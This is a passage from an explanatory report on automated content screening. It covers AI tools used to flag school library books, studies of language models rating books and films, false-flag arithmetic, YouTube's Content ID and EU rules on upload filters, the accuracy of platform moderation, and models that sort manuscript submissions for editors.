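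Another librarian in the district complained about Bookmarked in an email that 404 Media obtained for *‘BLOCKADE’*: "I feel like BookmarkED is flagging more each time you run it." The librarians had agreed to act only on material that ran throughout a book "taken as a whole", but the tool seemed to flag a book "if it has any content at all". She said she couldn't be sure.

Bookmarked's chief executive, Steve Wandler, told K-12 Dive that the software did not search the contents of books. It compared titles with negative publicity online and with lists of books that other districts had banned or that groups such as Moms for Liberty, which campaigns against such books, had circulated. This is hard to reconcile with the company's sales pitch to New Braunfels, which included AI content analysis. But if Wandler is right, the software may have flagged more books on each run because the lists had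 grown, and it couldn't consider a book as a whole because it never had the text.

One of its sources was PEN America, a free-speech group that records book removals to protest against them. PEN America has since added more than 4,500 titles to its database (Modan, 2026, *School district book bans rose further in 2025-26*). A tool that matches titles against lists could treat all of them as suspect. The Authors Guild (2026) calls this a "dangerous spiral", in which one community's objection gives the next a reason to object. Wandler shared the concern, admitted that part of his data was "hearsay", and planned a version for August 2026 that would examine the books' text.

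404 Media's article about AI scanners reports a campaign group's count of more than 1,400 books removed in New Braunfels, but according to Strong, librarians compiled that list themselves. Software flagged a separate list of 455 titles, and the district removed nearly half of them, including *A Streetcar Named Desire* and *On the Road*. The librarians moved many of the middle school books on their own list to the high schools, because managers had told them to do so if even one review or publisher suggested an older reader. "We were also self-censoring a little bit because we were terrified," Hunt said.

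People rejected roughly half of what the software flagged. The software was probably wrong more often than that, because the people deciding were under heavy pressure to remove books.

### What a model knows from a title

In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) measured what models produce when given only a book's title and author. They took 200 books that Americans had formally challenged and 200 of similar age and genre with no record of a challenge. They asked six models 17 questions about each book and searched the 40,800 answers for telltale words.

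The models almost never refused to discuss a book. They did describe the two groups differently:

| Share of answers that mention or contain | Challenged books | Other books |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 87.5% | 44.5% |
| LGBTQ+ themes | 24.6% | 1.0% |
| Race or racism | 30.4% | 14.0% |
| Violence | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| Warning phrases such as "mature content" | 44.6% | 33.3% |

Yu and colleagues estimate that about 65% of the challenged books really contain sexual content, against 5% of the others. They conclude that models exaggerate a real difference, and express this as

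$$M = P_c + \gamma\,(P_c - P_o)$$

where $M$ is how often a model mentions sexual content for challenged books, $P_c$ and $P_o$ are the true shares for challenged and other books, and γ is the degree of exaggeration. For GPT-4o γ is 0.53, which gives 0.65 + 0.53 × 0.60, or about 97%.

The results for ordinary books don't fit this account. If models exaggerated the contrast, they would mention sex in fewer than 5% of answers about ordinary books such as *Jane Eyre*, but they mentioned it in 44.5%. The true gap between the groups is 60 points and the gap in the answers is 43, so the models understated the difference. Much of this may come from the method. The word search counts "this book has no sexual content" as a mention, and several questions asked whether a teenager should read the book, which invites that sentence. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models falsely said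 a book had sexual content.

The study is better evidence that models repeat a book's reputation than that they can judge whether it breaks a rule. LGBTQ+ themes were the main ground of complaint for 25% of the challenged books, and they came up in 24.6% of the answers. Given only a title, a model answers much like someone who has followed the news about book challenges. Such answers are useful to a librarian who wants to know who has complained, but using them as evidence that the complaints were right is circular. The study also relied on the record of challenges to sort books into challenged and unchallenged, and the sorting is imperfect. It lists *The Kite Runner*, which Mason City removed, as unchallenged.

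The wording of the question also mattered. When asked for a "neutral library catalog note" on why a book "has been challenged or restricted", models gave warnings 19 points more often for challenged books than for others. When asked for the most explicit scenes, they gave warnings for nearly everything, and the gap disappeared.

### Questions that contain the answer

Some tools do process the text. BLOCKADE, which a conservative activist published online, sends an e-book file to a model from OpenAI or xAI. Its script lists about 300 words, each with a severity score that counts towards the book's total. It defines "educational inappropriateness" as "content offensive to conservative values" and tells the model to give no explanation. Jeremy Blackburn, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told 404 Media that asking for an explanation would be very useful in this kind of work. Without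 one, a school committee can't tell whether a high score reflects one brutal scene or a minor character who swears a lot.

Brooke Stephens, who runs Rated Books, a Utah site that campaigns to get books out of schools, has spent months testing Gemini and ChatGPT on passages she dislikes. She reported that AI "generally errs on the side of over-application rather than under" and may find breaches where she would find none. Her view that the models are too strict carries weight because she wants schools to remove more books.

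She also tested the models on an easy kind of rule. Under Utah's "bright-line" standard, certain depictions of sex disqualify a book whatever its literary merit, so the task is to find a passage and compare it with a definition. The New Braunfels librarians' standard is harder to apply because it depends on whether objectionable material runs through the whole book, a judgment of proportion that can't be made from a single passage. Even under Utah's simpler rule, Jessica Horton, who monitors challenges in one district there, won appeals in cases where review committees had relied on reviews from Rated Books that took passages out of context.

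Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, threatened to cut funding to districts that kept any of 2,266 books on a list that *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections* (Stroshane, 2026) describes as mainly AI-generated. Stroshane asked ChatGPT to summarize the educational merits of books on the list, and it found merits even in the ones Patrick objected to most. He presents this as the result of an objective legal standard. But asking for a book's merits presupposes that it has some, so ChatGPT would probably find merits in almost any book. His stronger point is that when a district puts a campaign group's rating scale in the prompt, the answers will reflect the group's values.

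### Reading a whole film

The closest thing to a proper test on complete works is *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026), which gave nine models the full subtitles of 1,012 films and asked them, among other tasks, to predict each film's official rating in ten countries. The subtitles for a film typically ran to about 40,000 to 45,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

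Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, matching the official rating 78% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol matched it 65% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout, the weakest, 34%. Newer and larger models generally did better, though the test doesn't separate the effects of age and size. GPT-5 Nano, a small model from an earlier generation, matched the rating 44% of the time. When Gemini was wrong, it was off by an average of about 1.4 steps on the national scale, so most of its errors put a film in a neighbouring category.

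Capable models can still do badly at applying a country's official standard, as they did in France. Some 72% of the films have the same French rating, presumably the one for all audiences, so a program that gave every film that rating would be right 72% of the time. Of the nine models, only Gemini did better, by less than two percentage points. Overall, the models averaged 32%, and 95% of their errors were too strict. They probably applied standards closer to America's, which are more cautious than France's. In Brazil, where the most common rating covers 31% of films, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 56%.

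Two models can be equally accurate and still err in opposite directions. Nayeem and colleagues also asked models for the minimum age that Common Sense Media, an American guide for parents, recommends for each film. Gemini and Sol were both within a year of the guide about 80% of the time. But Sol's age was too high for 48% of films and too low for 21%, while Gemini's was too high for 15% and too low for 51%. A streaming service that switched from one to the other would change how strict it was, even if its policy stayed the same.

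The models' judgments of the same film also varied. Sol matched official ratings 67% of the time with English subtitles and 62% of the time with Persian ones.

The best models identified strong swear words almost perfectly. Sol scored 99.6% on a measure that combines the share of relevant lines a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct, but it scored 40% for mild obscenity. Across all kinds of bad language, Sol found 96% of the relevant lines, but 29% of the lines it picked didn't belong. A smaller share of DeepSeek V4 Pro's picks were wrong, but it missed more than half of the relevant lines.

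The models had more trouble with plots than with swear words. Another model judged that about 80% of the nine models' plot synopses left out a major event and 71% invented one. Subtitles don't identify who is speaking, which makes the task harder than reading a novel. Still, the Comics Code required good to defeat evil in every story, and applying a rule like that requires knowing how the story ends.

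The headline figures may overstate the models' ability, because film ratings are all over the web and a model that recognizes *Titanic* from its dialogue may be recalling its rating. The test also puts the models at a disadvantage, because official classifiers watch the film while the models get only the subtitles.

### Why a rating may suit a model better than a ban

*Rating for Parents* (2019) describes the first attempt to predict American film ratings from scripts. Its system combined the dialogue, the emotions in it and the film's genre, and its makers hoped that producers could use it before shooting began. It would give studios the kind of feedback Breen sent them by letter, but faster. Netflix already uses software to help rate its own films for Britain and Australia. Its staff identify and tag what each film contains, and a program turns the tags into a rating under the national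 rules.

Rating films has several advantages over screening manuscripts as a task for a machine. Rating errors vary in severity, and a film rated for 15-year-olds that should have been rated for 12-year-olds loses only part of its audience, whereas a rejected manuscript loses all of it. Errors are also easier to notice and correct, because the film is out and parents and distributors can complain about its rating. Past ratings are public, so a new system can be tested against them, but few publishers would release their rejected manuscripts for this purpose.

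The advantage shrinks where a rating decides access. In New Braunfels, librarians moved hundreds of middle school books to the high schools because some reviewer had suggested each one for older readers. When Strong asked Hunt whether that was banning, she said, "I think so," because it took the books away from 14-year-olds whom they suited. In Russia, a book with a drug label must be wrapped in plastic and restricted to adults. But even a restrictive label lets some people read the book. The Texas Tribune reports that the Lubbock district removed a novel by Jesse Andrews from its elementary and middle schools but kept it in its high schools, where the superintendent could defend it.

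### What a 5% error rate does to 10,000 manuscripts

A screening model can be right about nearly every book and still be wrong about most of the books it flags. Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 manuscripts, 1% of which break its rule, with a model that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The model would flag 585 manuscripts, and 495 of them would not break the rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Doesn't break it |
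|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 |

Of 585 flagged manuscripts, 495 are harmless, so a flag is right about 15% of the time. If the publisher rejected everything the model flagged, it would turn away more than five acceptable books for every bad one it stopped. In general,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b\,c}{b\,c + (1-b)\,f}$$

where $b$ is the share of works that break the rule, $c$ is the share of breaches the model catches, and $f$ is the share of acceptable works it wrongly flags. When breaches are rare, $f$ matters far more than $c$. Even a perfect catch rate would add only ten right flags to the 585, but cutting $f$ from 5% to 1% would remove 396 wrong ones.

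The 5% is hypothetical, but it isn't harsh. If ChatGPT's three mistakes in Mason City were all books it wrongly removed, it made them on at most 34 titles that didn't break the law, a rate of about 9%.

The same model would look much better on a list like Mason City's. If 20 of 50 commonly challenged books broke the law, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag one or two, so more than 90% of its flags would be right. A vendor could truthfully advertise that result, but five out of six of the tool's flags on a publisher's general submissions would still be wrong.

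A system that checks books in pieces, as Eksmo's does, is more likely to wrongly flag a long book than a short one. Suppose a model correctly clears 99.9% of harmless passages and checks a 300-page novel as 60 passages. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless novel is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8%, so it would flag about one such novel in 17.

Running the tool several times can reduce wrong flags or multiply them, depending on how the publisher uses the results. If the 5% errors were independent and the publisher acted only on books flagged twice in two runs, wrong flags would fall from 495 to about 25, and the model would still catch 81 of the 100 breaches. If the publisher kept every flag from five runs, about 2,240 acceptable books would be flagged. In practice the errors aren't independent. A passage that looks bad out of context, like the dealer's speech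 in *Low Water*, will be flagged on most runs, and other models may well flag it too because they were trained on much of the same text.

So a person has to read the flagged books. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature proposed that a person verify the results of every AI review of a library book within 20 business days. At the imaginary publisher, reviewers would have to check 585 manuscripts to find the 90 that break the rule, and they would be strongly tempted to stop checking carefully after the first few dozen false alarms.

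### Are people any more consistent?

Little evidence exists on how often human censors agreed with each other. Breen's office sent a studio one letter per script, so its files can't show how often two of his readers would have disagreed. When two bodies judged the same works, they often disagreed sharply. The 1956 Cincinnati committee objected to more than half of the comics it read that Murphy's reviewers had approved. In New Braunfels, a committee of parents and other residents voted unanimously in 2026 to keep Tiffany D. Jackson's novel *Allegedly* in the high school, but the school board banned it anyway.

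Those disagreements came more from differing standards than from inattention, and people's standards also change over time. Hunt found that suppliers who had recommended a book for ninth grade and up when the district bought it now recommended it for tenth grade. They were hardly more consistent than a model that gives two different answers to a question about *The Kite Runner*.

It would be useful to compare how often a model disagrees with a person to how often two people disagree with each other. Gemini gave exactly the age that Common Sense Media recommends for only 34% of films. If a second Common Sense Media reviewer, watching the same films without knowing the first one's answers, would also match them only a third of the time, then Gemini is already as good as Common Sense Media's own reviewers.

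## What does automated screening do to speech on online platforms?

Automated screening on the largest platforms acts on millions of posts, videos and accounts a day, and Meta estimates that roughly one removal in ten is a mistake. Researchers know much less about what people stop writing because of it. The best study of this, on Facebook comments, found that people whose comments Facebook deleted soon went back to commenting and broke fewer rules, but it didn't examine what they wrote about.

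### What happens at upload

Studios sent their scripts to Breen's office and waited for a letter, but most online posts face no noticeable wait because software checks them in moments. A fingerprint match can block a post at once. Otherwise, the post's classifier scores determine what happens next.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, describe the arrangement for Facebook comments that might threaten or incite violence. A classifier gave each comment a score $S$ between 0 and 1, and Facebook set two thresholds:

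$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{leave} & S < t_{\text{hide}} \\ \text{hide} & t_{\text{hide}} \le S < t_{\text{delete}} \\ \text{delete} & S \ge t_{\text{delete}} \end{cases}$$

A hidden comment stays on the site, but readers see it only if they change the default setting to show all comments. When Facebook deletes a comment, it warns the author, and other readers see no sign that the comment existed. Facebook also blocks repeat offenders from posting for 24 hours. Users still report comments that the classifier scored low, and platforms send some doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

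### YouTube's Content ID

Suppose a film student uploads a video essay about the interrupted kiss in *Notorious* and includes a minute of the scene. The company that owns the film has given YouTube a reference copy, and Content ID, YouTube's copyright-matching system, matches the clip to it. YouTube then applies the policy the owner chose in advance, which may be to block the essay, collect its advertising revenue or only track its views. At this stage nobody considers whether the essay is criticism, which American law often allows as fair use. When the software is uncertain about a match, YouTube holds the claim in a queue. YouTube also expects rights holders to devote staff time to running the system.

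Most Content ID claims on YouTube leave the video up. Rights holders chose to collect the revenue on over 90% of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Vertical videos of one to three minutes are an exception, because an active claim blocks them whatever policy the owner chose, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*.

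| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368, up 14% on 2024 |
| Rights holders who made claims | 4,454 |
| Share of all copyright actions on YouTube | 99.48% |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608, or 0.51% |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67%, down from 70% in 2024 |
| Appeals that uploaders won after losing a dispute | 75% |

The dispute rate could be so low because nearly all the claims are right, or because most people with a wrong claim against them give up. The two can be put into one formula:

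$$\text{share of claims that are wrong} = \frac{d\,w}{q}$$

Here $d$ is the share of claims that uploaders dispute, $w$ is the share of disputes they win, and $q$ is the share of wrongly claimed uploaders who dispute. If all wrongly claimed uploaders dispute, about 0.35% of claims are wrong. If only one in twenty disputes, 6.9% are wrong, or about 173 million claims in 2025. YouTube's published figures don't include $q$.

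EFF thinks uploaders rarely dispute claims because they are resigned to them, having no comparable site to move to. The procedure also discourages disputes, because the claimant is the first to judge them and an uploader who persists and loses can get a copyright strike against the channel. But many uploaders may not care if, for example, a record company collects a few cents from a wedding video they weren't making money from.

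An uploader can win a dispute even when the claim was valid, because Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* counts a dispute as won if the claimant doesn't reply in time. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that rights holders requested through YouTube's public web form, about twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. That may be because a removal takes down the whole video, or because more of those requests are bad. YouTube's staff judged over 6% of web-form requests to be probably false.

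In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand test videos in private mode instead of relying on disputes. They report an over-enforcement rate of 45% (videos Content ID wrongly flagged) and an under-enforcement rate of 45% (videos it should have flagged but didn't). They blame the wrong flags on copyright trolls, who claim material they have no right to. Because the matching technology is advanced, they trace the problem to YouTube's rules on who may use the system. The researchers chose the videos, so these aren't error rates for the 2.5 billion real claims, but they make it hard to believe that 99.65% of claims are right.

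### What the EU's Court of Justice required of upload filters

European copyright law pushes large platforms towards systems like Content ID. Article 17 of a 2019 directive makes them directly liable for protected works that users upload, unless they actively try to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Upload filters were a major point of dispute while the law was being prepared, according to Verfassungsblog's *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (2022). Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul Article 17 as a breach of free expression.

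The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) dismissed the request but accepted much of Poland's premise. The judges agreed that platforms would in practice have to check uploads before publication, often with automatic tools, and that this limits users' freedom of expression. They upheld the article because they found limits in it that make the restriction proportionate:

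- Platforms may not use measures that block lawful uploads. A filter that can't adequately tell lawful from unlawful content is incompatible with free expression.
- National law must let users upload material for purposes such as parody and pastiche, and platforms must tell users about these exceptions.
- A platform is liable only for works about which the rights holder has given it the necessary information.
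- Nobody can require a platform to block content if it would have to make its own independent assessment to find the content unlawful.
- Users must have procedures for challenging a platform that blocks lawful content by mistake.

The fourth limit matters most for the student's essay. Someone has to judge the essay's purpose to decide whether it is criticism or just a free way to watch the scene, so the law shouldn't oblige YouTube to block it automatically. Deciding to block a copy of the whole film doesn't require that judgment.

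The judges set a standard for filters in general, without testing a particular one, and told national governments to apply the article accordingly. If Content ID blocked lawful videos at anything like the rate Bechtold and colleagues found, that would be hard to reconcile with the first limit. But most claims redirect money and leave the video up, and a ruling about blocking doesn't obviously cover them. The Court also didn't adopt Llansó's view that having to pass a filter before speaking is wrong however accurate the filter is.

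### How much do platforms screen?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send the European Commission a record of each moderation decision, with reasons, for a public database. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.8 billion decisions in six months, 43% of them fully automated. Most of these decisions have little to do with speech. A separate monthly tally of the same records, also titled *DSA Transparency Database*, shows that marketplaces dominate the totals and that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month.

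*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers only the eight largest social media platforms, which recorded 630 million decisions in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. More than three-quarters of Meta's decisions concerned accounts, so even this smaller figure overstates how many posts the platforms acted on.

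Nobody outside the companies can say how many of these decisions software made alone. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although Meta's separate reports to the Commission describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as free of automation and also recorded nearly all of them on the day the post appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. YouTube's database entries include about 170,000 actions that it took on its own initiative under its content rules, while its own report for the same months lists 30 million.

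Gaps like these make it hard to check whether platforms keep their promises. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion decisions from the eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. TikTok said it had created new automatic measures for the elections, but the researchers found no meaningful change in enforcement patterns on any platform. Either the platforms adjusted very little or the database is too coarse to show what they did.

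### How often are the platforms wrong?

Large platforms must also tell the Commission how well their software performs. Trujillo and colleagues collected the companies' own figures for precision (how many flags are right) and recall (how many breaches the software catches) in the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
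| TikTok | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 86% | 0.15% |

YouTube and X are probably measuring different things, since it is hard to believe that YouTube's software misses 998 breaches in every 1,000 while X's misses about 13. Facebook also reported 100% accuracy, which means little because so few posts break a rule that a program approving everything would score nearly as well.

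Users win appeals more often than these precision figures suggest. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. People mostly appeal when they think they're in the right, so the error rate for all decisions is surely lower.

Meta's January 2025 estimate of its wrongful removals left out its action against mass spam. The company then began to rely more on users' reports to find less serious breaches. Meta later reported that its mistakes in the United States had halved, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that it didn't explain how it calculated this. Social Media Today points out that a company removing far less will make fewer mistakes anyway. It adds that Meta's own detection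 of bullying and harassment, as opposed to users' reports, had dropped by 20%.

The number of wrong removals seems to have fallen more than their share of all removals. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so up to one in ten was wrong on Facebook and up to about one in eight on Instagram. Those rates are at or near the lower end of the January estimate of one to two in ten. Meta also reported wrongly removing less than 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items posted that quarter, but that could still be many mistakes, since 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Meta acknowledges that the people who check the sampled removals sometimes label them wrongly.

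During 2026 Meta shifted more of its content review to AI, which was doing half of it by June, and the company planned to go much further, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). In November Meta told the *Guardian* that its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more breaches. Employees told the same newspaper that the systems often wrongly removed posts and missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while the hard cases get worse. The 13% gain is also modest, since it means 87 mistakes where human reviewers would have made 100.

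Some of that autumn's mistakes affected elections and protest. Meta restricted a Senate candidate in Florida, the No Kings protest coalition in the United States and the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and each time it blamed errors in its systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who lose their accounts by mistake can often appeal only through more AI, which may well repeat the first system's mistake.

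### Who gets flagged by mistake?

Some groups get more than their share of wrong flags. People who label a classifier's training examples may mistake a friendly phrase for an insult if they don't speak the dialect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers had trouble with dialect and context.

Speakers of smaller languages can't easily find out how accurately automated screening handles their posts. EU law requires large platforms to report accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram did so in full. X covered seven languages, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

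Automatic filtering of slurs is a particular problem for gay people and other minorities, who sometimes use slurs about themselves. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) used their own channels on Twitch, a live-streaming site, to send over 107,000 messages through its automatic filter. On some sets of examples, up to 94% of the hateful messages got through. When the researchers added slurs to those messages, the filter caught all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or to empower. These are the worst results across several sets, but they suggest that the filter reacted mainly to vocabulary. Such a filter would be more likely to block a gay streamer who uses slurs in jokes with friends than a bigot who avoids the listed words.

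Platforms that replace a word filter with an LLM still have to decide how to treat slurs. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including Google's Perspective and models from OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups, according to TUN's *Divergence in AI Models’ Hate Speech Detection Revealed in New Study*, and the systems often disagreed about identical sentences. Some sentences used a slur in a compliment, saying that all members of the group are great people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool still treated the slur as harmful, while others seemed to judge the sentence by its overall sentiment.

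Neither answer is clearly a mistake, because a platform might ban slurs outright or ban only contempt. A model that applies one policy will look wrong under the other. But a platform may end up with whichever policy its chosen model happens to apply. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, but they also differ in strictness, as Gemini and Sol did when they recommended ages for films.

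### Do people learn the rules or fall silent?

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults made on Facebook in the summer of 2022. They compared what people did after their comments scored just above or just below the deletion threshold. Jia and Strömberg used a similar design for films, with a date as the cutoff.

The threshold wasn't a perfect dividing line. Facebook deleted some comments below it after users reported them, and other systems spared some comments above it. The researchers therefore divided the jump in behaviour by the jump in the chance of deletion:

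$$\text{effect of a deletion} = \frac{Y_{\text{above}} - Y_{\text{below}}}{D_{\text{above}} - D_{\text{below}}}$$

Here $Y$ is the average of some later behaviour, such as the number of comments a person writes that week, and $D$ is the share of comments that Facebook deleted. As an invented example, if Facebook deleted 60% of comments just above the line and 10% of those just below it, and people whose comments were just above the line wrote two fewer comments on average, the effect of a deletion would be two divided by the 0.5 difference in deletion rates, or four fewer comments.

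People just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments in the following week, and Facebook hid or deleted 0.23 of them on average. For people with no recent breach, deletion changed the totals as follows:

| Days after the deletion | Change in comments written | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −5.7 | −0.14 |
| 21 | −4.0 (not significant) | −0.20 |
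| 28 | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.19 |

In the first week, people wrote about a third fewer comments and had about half as many hidden or deleted. After four weeks, the drop in comments was no longer detectable, but people were still breaking the rules less. The researchers conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. One of the three, Cheng, worked at Meta, but the method is sound and the researchers state its limits.

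The same numbers could also result from people avoiding one subject. Someone who stops writing about the police and writes about baseball instead will post as much as before and have fewer comments deleted. The study counted comments and didn't examine their subjects. Fewer deletions may also mean that some people found wording the classifier misses. The four-week estimate ranges from ten fewer comments to six more, so it doesn't rule out a lasting drop in commenting.

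The effect on other people's comments is easier to interpret. In threads with 20 comments or fewer, deleting one comment led to about 13 fewer later comments, compared with about 28 received by similar threads. Much of the drop came from other participants, and Facebook also hid or deleted fewer of their comments. They couldn't see the deletion, so it couldn't have frightened them. More likely, the comment would have started a quarrel, and without it there was less to reply to.

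Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anyone. Facebook warned authors when it deleted a comment, not when it hid one, so an author who didn't know that a comment was hidden wouldn't have learned from its removal from view or been deterred by it.

The effect also depends on which rule the platform enforces. This classifier looked for threats and incitement, which few people will miss. A rule against sexual content or "misinformation" might discourage far more speech that a platform means to allow. Researchers could test this with the same method by rereading the comments just above the threshold, picking out those that broke no rule, and checking whether the people who wrote them later avoided the subject. Those people had no breach to correct, so avoiding the subject would be a chilling effect.

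The evidence that YouTube creators change their videos to avoid automated flags comes from creators' testimony. A white paper by EFF, quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online*, describes creators who leave out clips they could lawfully use, or repeatedly edit a video until Content ID stops flagging it. One creator with more than a million subscribers told EFF that "the only thing that matters is are you smarter than a robot". EFF campaigns against mandatory filters, and its account doesn't establish how common these practices are.

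Other creators complain publicly. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, studied videos in which YouTubers describe and contest copyright claims against them and criticize the system. Public complaints help most when the creator already has an audience. Gaines saved the last panel of "Judgment Day" by threatening to go to the press, and a YouTuber with a million subscribers can apply similar pressure, but one with forty subscribers can't.

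## What happens when models sort submissions for editors?

Unlike a YouTube video, which goes out unless something stops it, a novel, magazine essay or journal article is published only if somebody reads it and picks it. Editorial triage means sorting submissions to decide which ones an editor reads closely. A manuscript ranked near the bottom has broken no rule, so there is no passage to cut and no decision to appeal. The author gets a form letter or hears nothing.

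Long before software, publishers had people sort their unsolicited manuscripts, known as the slush pile. The sorter was often a young assistant who read a few pages of each. Many large publishers eventually refused to consider anything that didn't come through a literary agent, which mostly shifted the sorting to agents.

### The cutoff moves with the pile

*The New Atlantis*, an American magazine of essays on science and technology, used to receive fewer than ten unsolicited submissions a month. In July 2026 it received 83. If its editors have time to read only ten a month properly, they have gone from reading every submission to reading about one in eight, with no change in their standards.

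A publisher that screens for drug references chooses its threshold, but when an editor reads only the ten submissions a model ranks highest, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. An essay that the editor would have read in a quiet month can therefore go unread in a busy one.

Suppose five of the 83 essays are worth publishing, and a model puts three of them in its top ten. The editor reads those ten and is pleased to find three good essays, because ten picked at random would contain 0.6 on average. She won't learn about the other two unless she also reads some of the rejects. She adopted the model because she had no time to read, and even if she read ten of the 73 rejects each month, she would find a missed essay only about every four months.

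Models also cause part of the pressure on editors. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions for a few weeks in early 2023 because so many people were sending it machine-written stories. More than 4 million books came out in the United States in 2025, a third more than the year before, according to The Week's *When bots write books*. Nearly all of that rise came from self-published books, which no editor has to read, so the figure shows how easy it has become to produce a book but doesn't measure how many submissions editors receive.

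### Who admits to using a model?

Book publishers say very little about using AI to sort submissions. None of the more than 30 book editors whom Dorn (2026) approached for *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI* would tell her how they were handling AI-written submissions, let alone whether they used AI themselves.

Publishers have some reason to keep quiet about using AI to sort submissions. In April 2024 the science-fiction publisher Angry Robot announced that it would use a system called Storywise to help sort an open call for manuscripts. It assured authors that the system would not learn from their work, but writers objected to any use of AI in judging manuscripts, and the publisher quickly dropped the plan, as Cader (2024) reports in *Open Submissions, Closed to AI*.

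Individual editors seem to have started using AI without announcing it. According to AI Humanist's *Please understand whatever you feed to AI you publish in AI*, the literary agent Gordon Wise told the trade magazine The Bookseller in spring 2026 that editors were uploading confidential manuscripts to ChatGPT to help them "read" books quickly, and that conversations at the London Book Fair suggested the practice was widespread. The publishing journalist Jane Friedman also drew on conversations at the fair in *Editors and publishers using AI for manuscript summaries*, but wrote only that "some editors" do it. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes a count of editors.

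The Book Industry Study Group, an American trade body, surveyed book professionals and found that nearly half use AI at work and 98% have significant concerns about it, Publishers Weekly reports. But that half includes people who use it to write advertising copy or tidy up spreadsheets, so the figure doesn't show how many use it to sort submissions.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, responded in April 2026 with a statement and two contract clauses. One clause bars publishers from uploading a manuscript to "consumer-facing AI systems" for summaries or assessments unless the author agrees in writing. The statement asks for written permission before a work goes into any AI (Authors Guild, 2026). This difference matters because the largest publishers don't need a consumer chatbot. Penguin Random House gave its staff an internal ChatGPT tool in April 2024, according to Publishers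 Weekly's *The Publishing Workshops Taking a Red Pen to AI* (2025). An editor who used such a tool to assess a novel without the author's written permission would respect the clause but not the statement. Friedman, in *Authors Guild adds a new AI clause to their model contract*, thinks big publishers will inevitably use their own systems for all kinds of tasks, because sales and publicity staff can't read every book and most editors wish they had an assistant.

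Some magazines promise human selection. The Yale Review's *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires human editors to select, edit and fact-check everything the magazine publishes, and limits AI to jobs such as calendars and planning. The *Artificial Intelligence Policy* of Undark, a science magazine, reserves "final choices" for human editors, which is a looser phrase, but it also restricts AI to light copy-editing and non-editorial work.

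Journal publishers tend to make the looser kind of promise. About a year after ChatGPT came out, The Chronicle's *We're All Using It* asked fifteen major publishers about AI in editing and reviewing. The five that replied, which publish some 7,700 journals, said that AI tools, if they used any, were never the sole decider. A journal could truthfully say the same if its editor glanced at each paper the software ranked last and rejected it. Publishers are openly interested in AI screening. An IEEE director, quoted in Silverchair's *AI transformation of scholarly publishing in 2026*, sees "great opportunity" in tools that spot unsuitable submissions early.

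Film studios and agencies have long paid readers to write "coverage", which is a synopsis of a script with comments and a verdict of pass, consider or recommend. Most executives read the coverage before deciding whether to open the script. Cinelytic, whose forecasting software Warner Bros. licensed in 2020, began selling automated coverage in 2024. It is difficult to learn which studios reject scripts because of such reports.

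### A summary can reject a book

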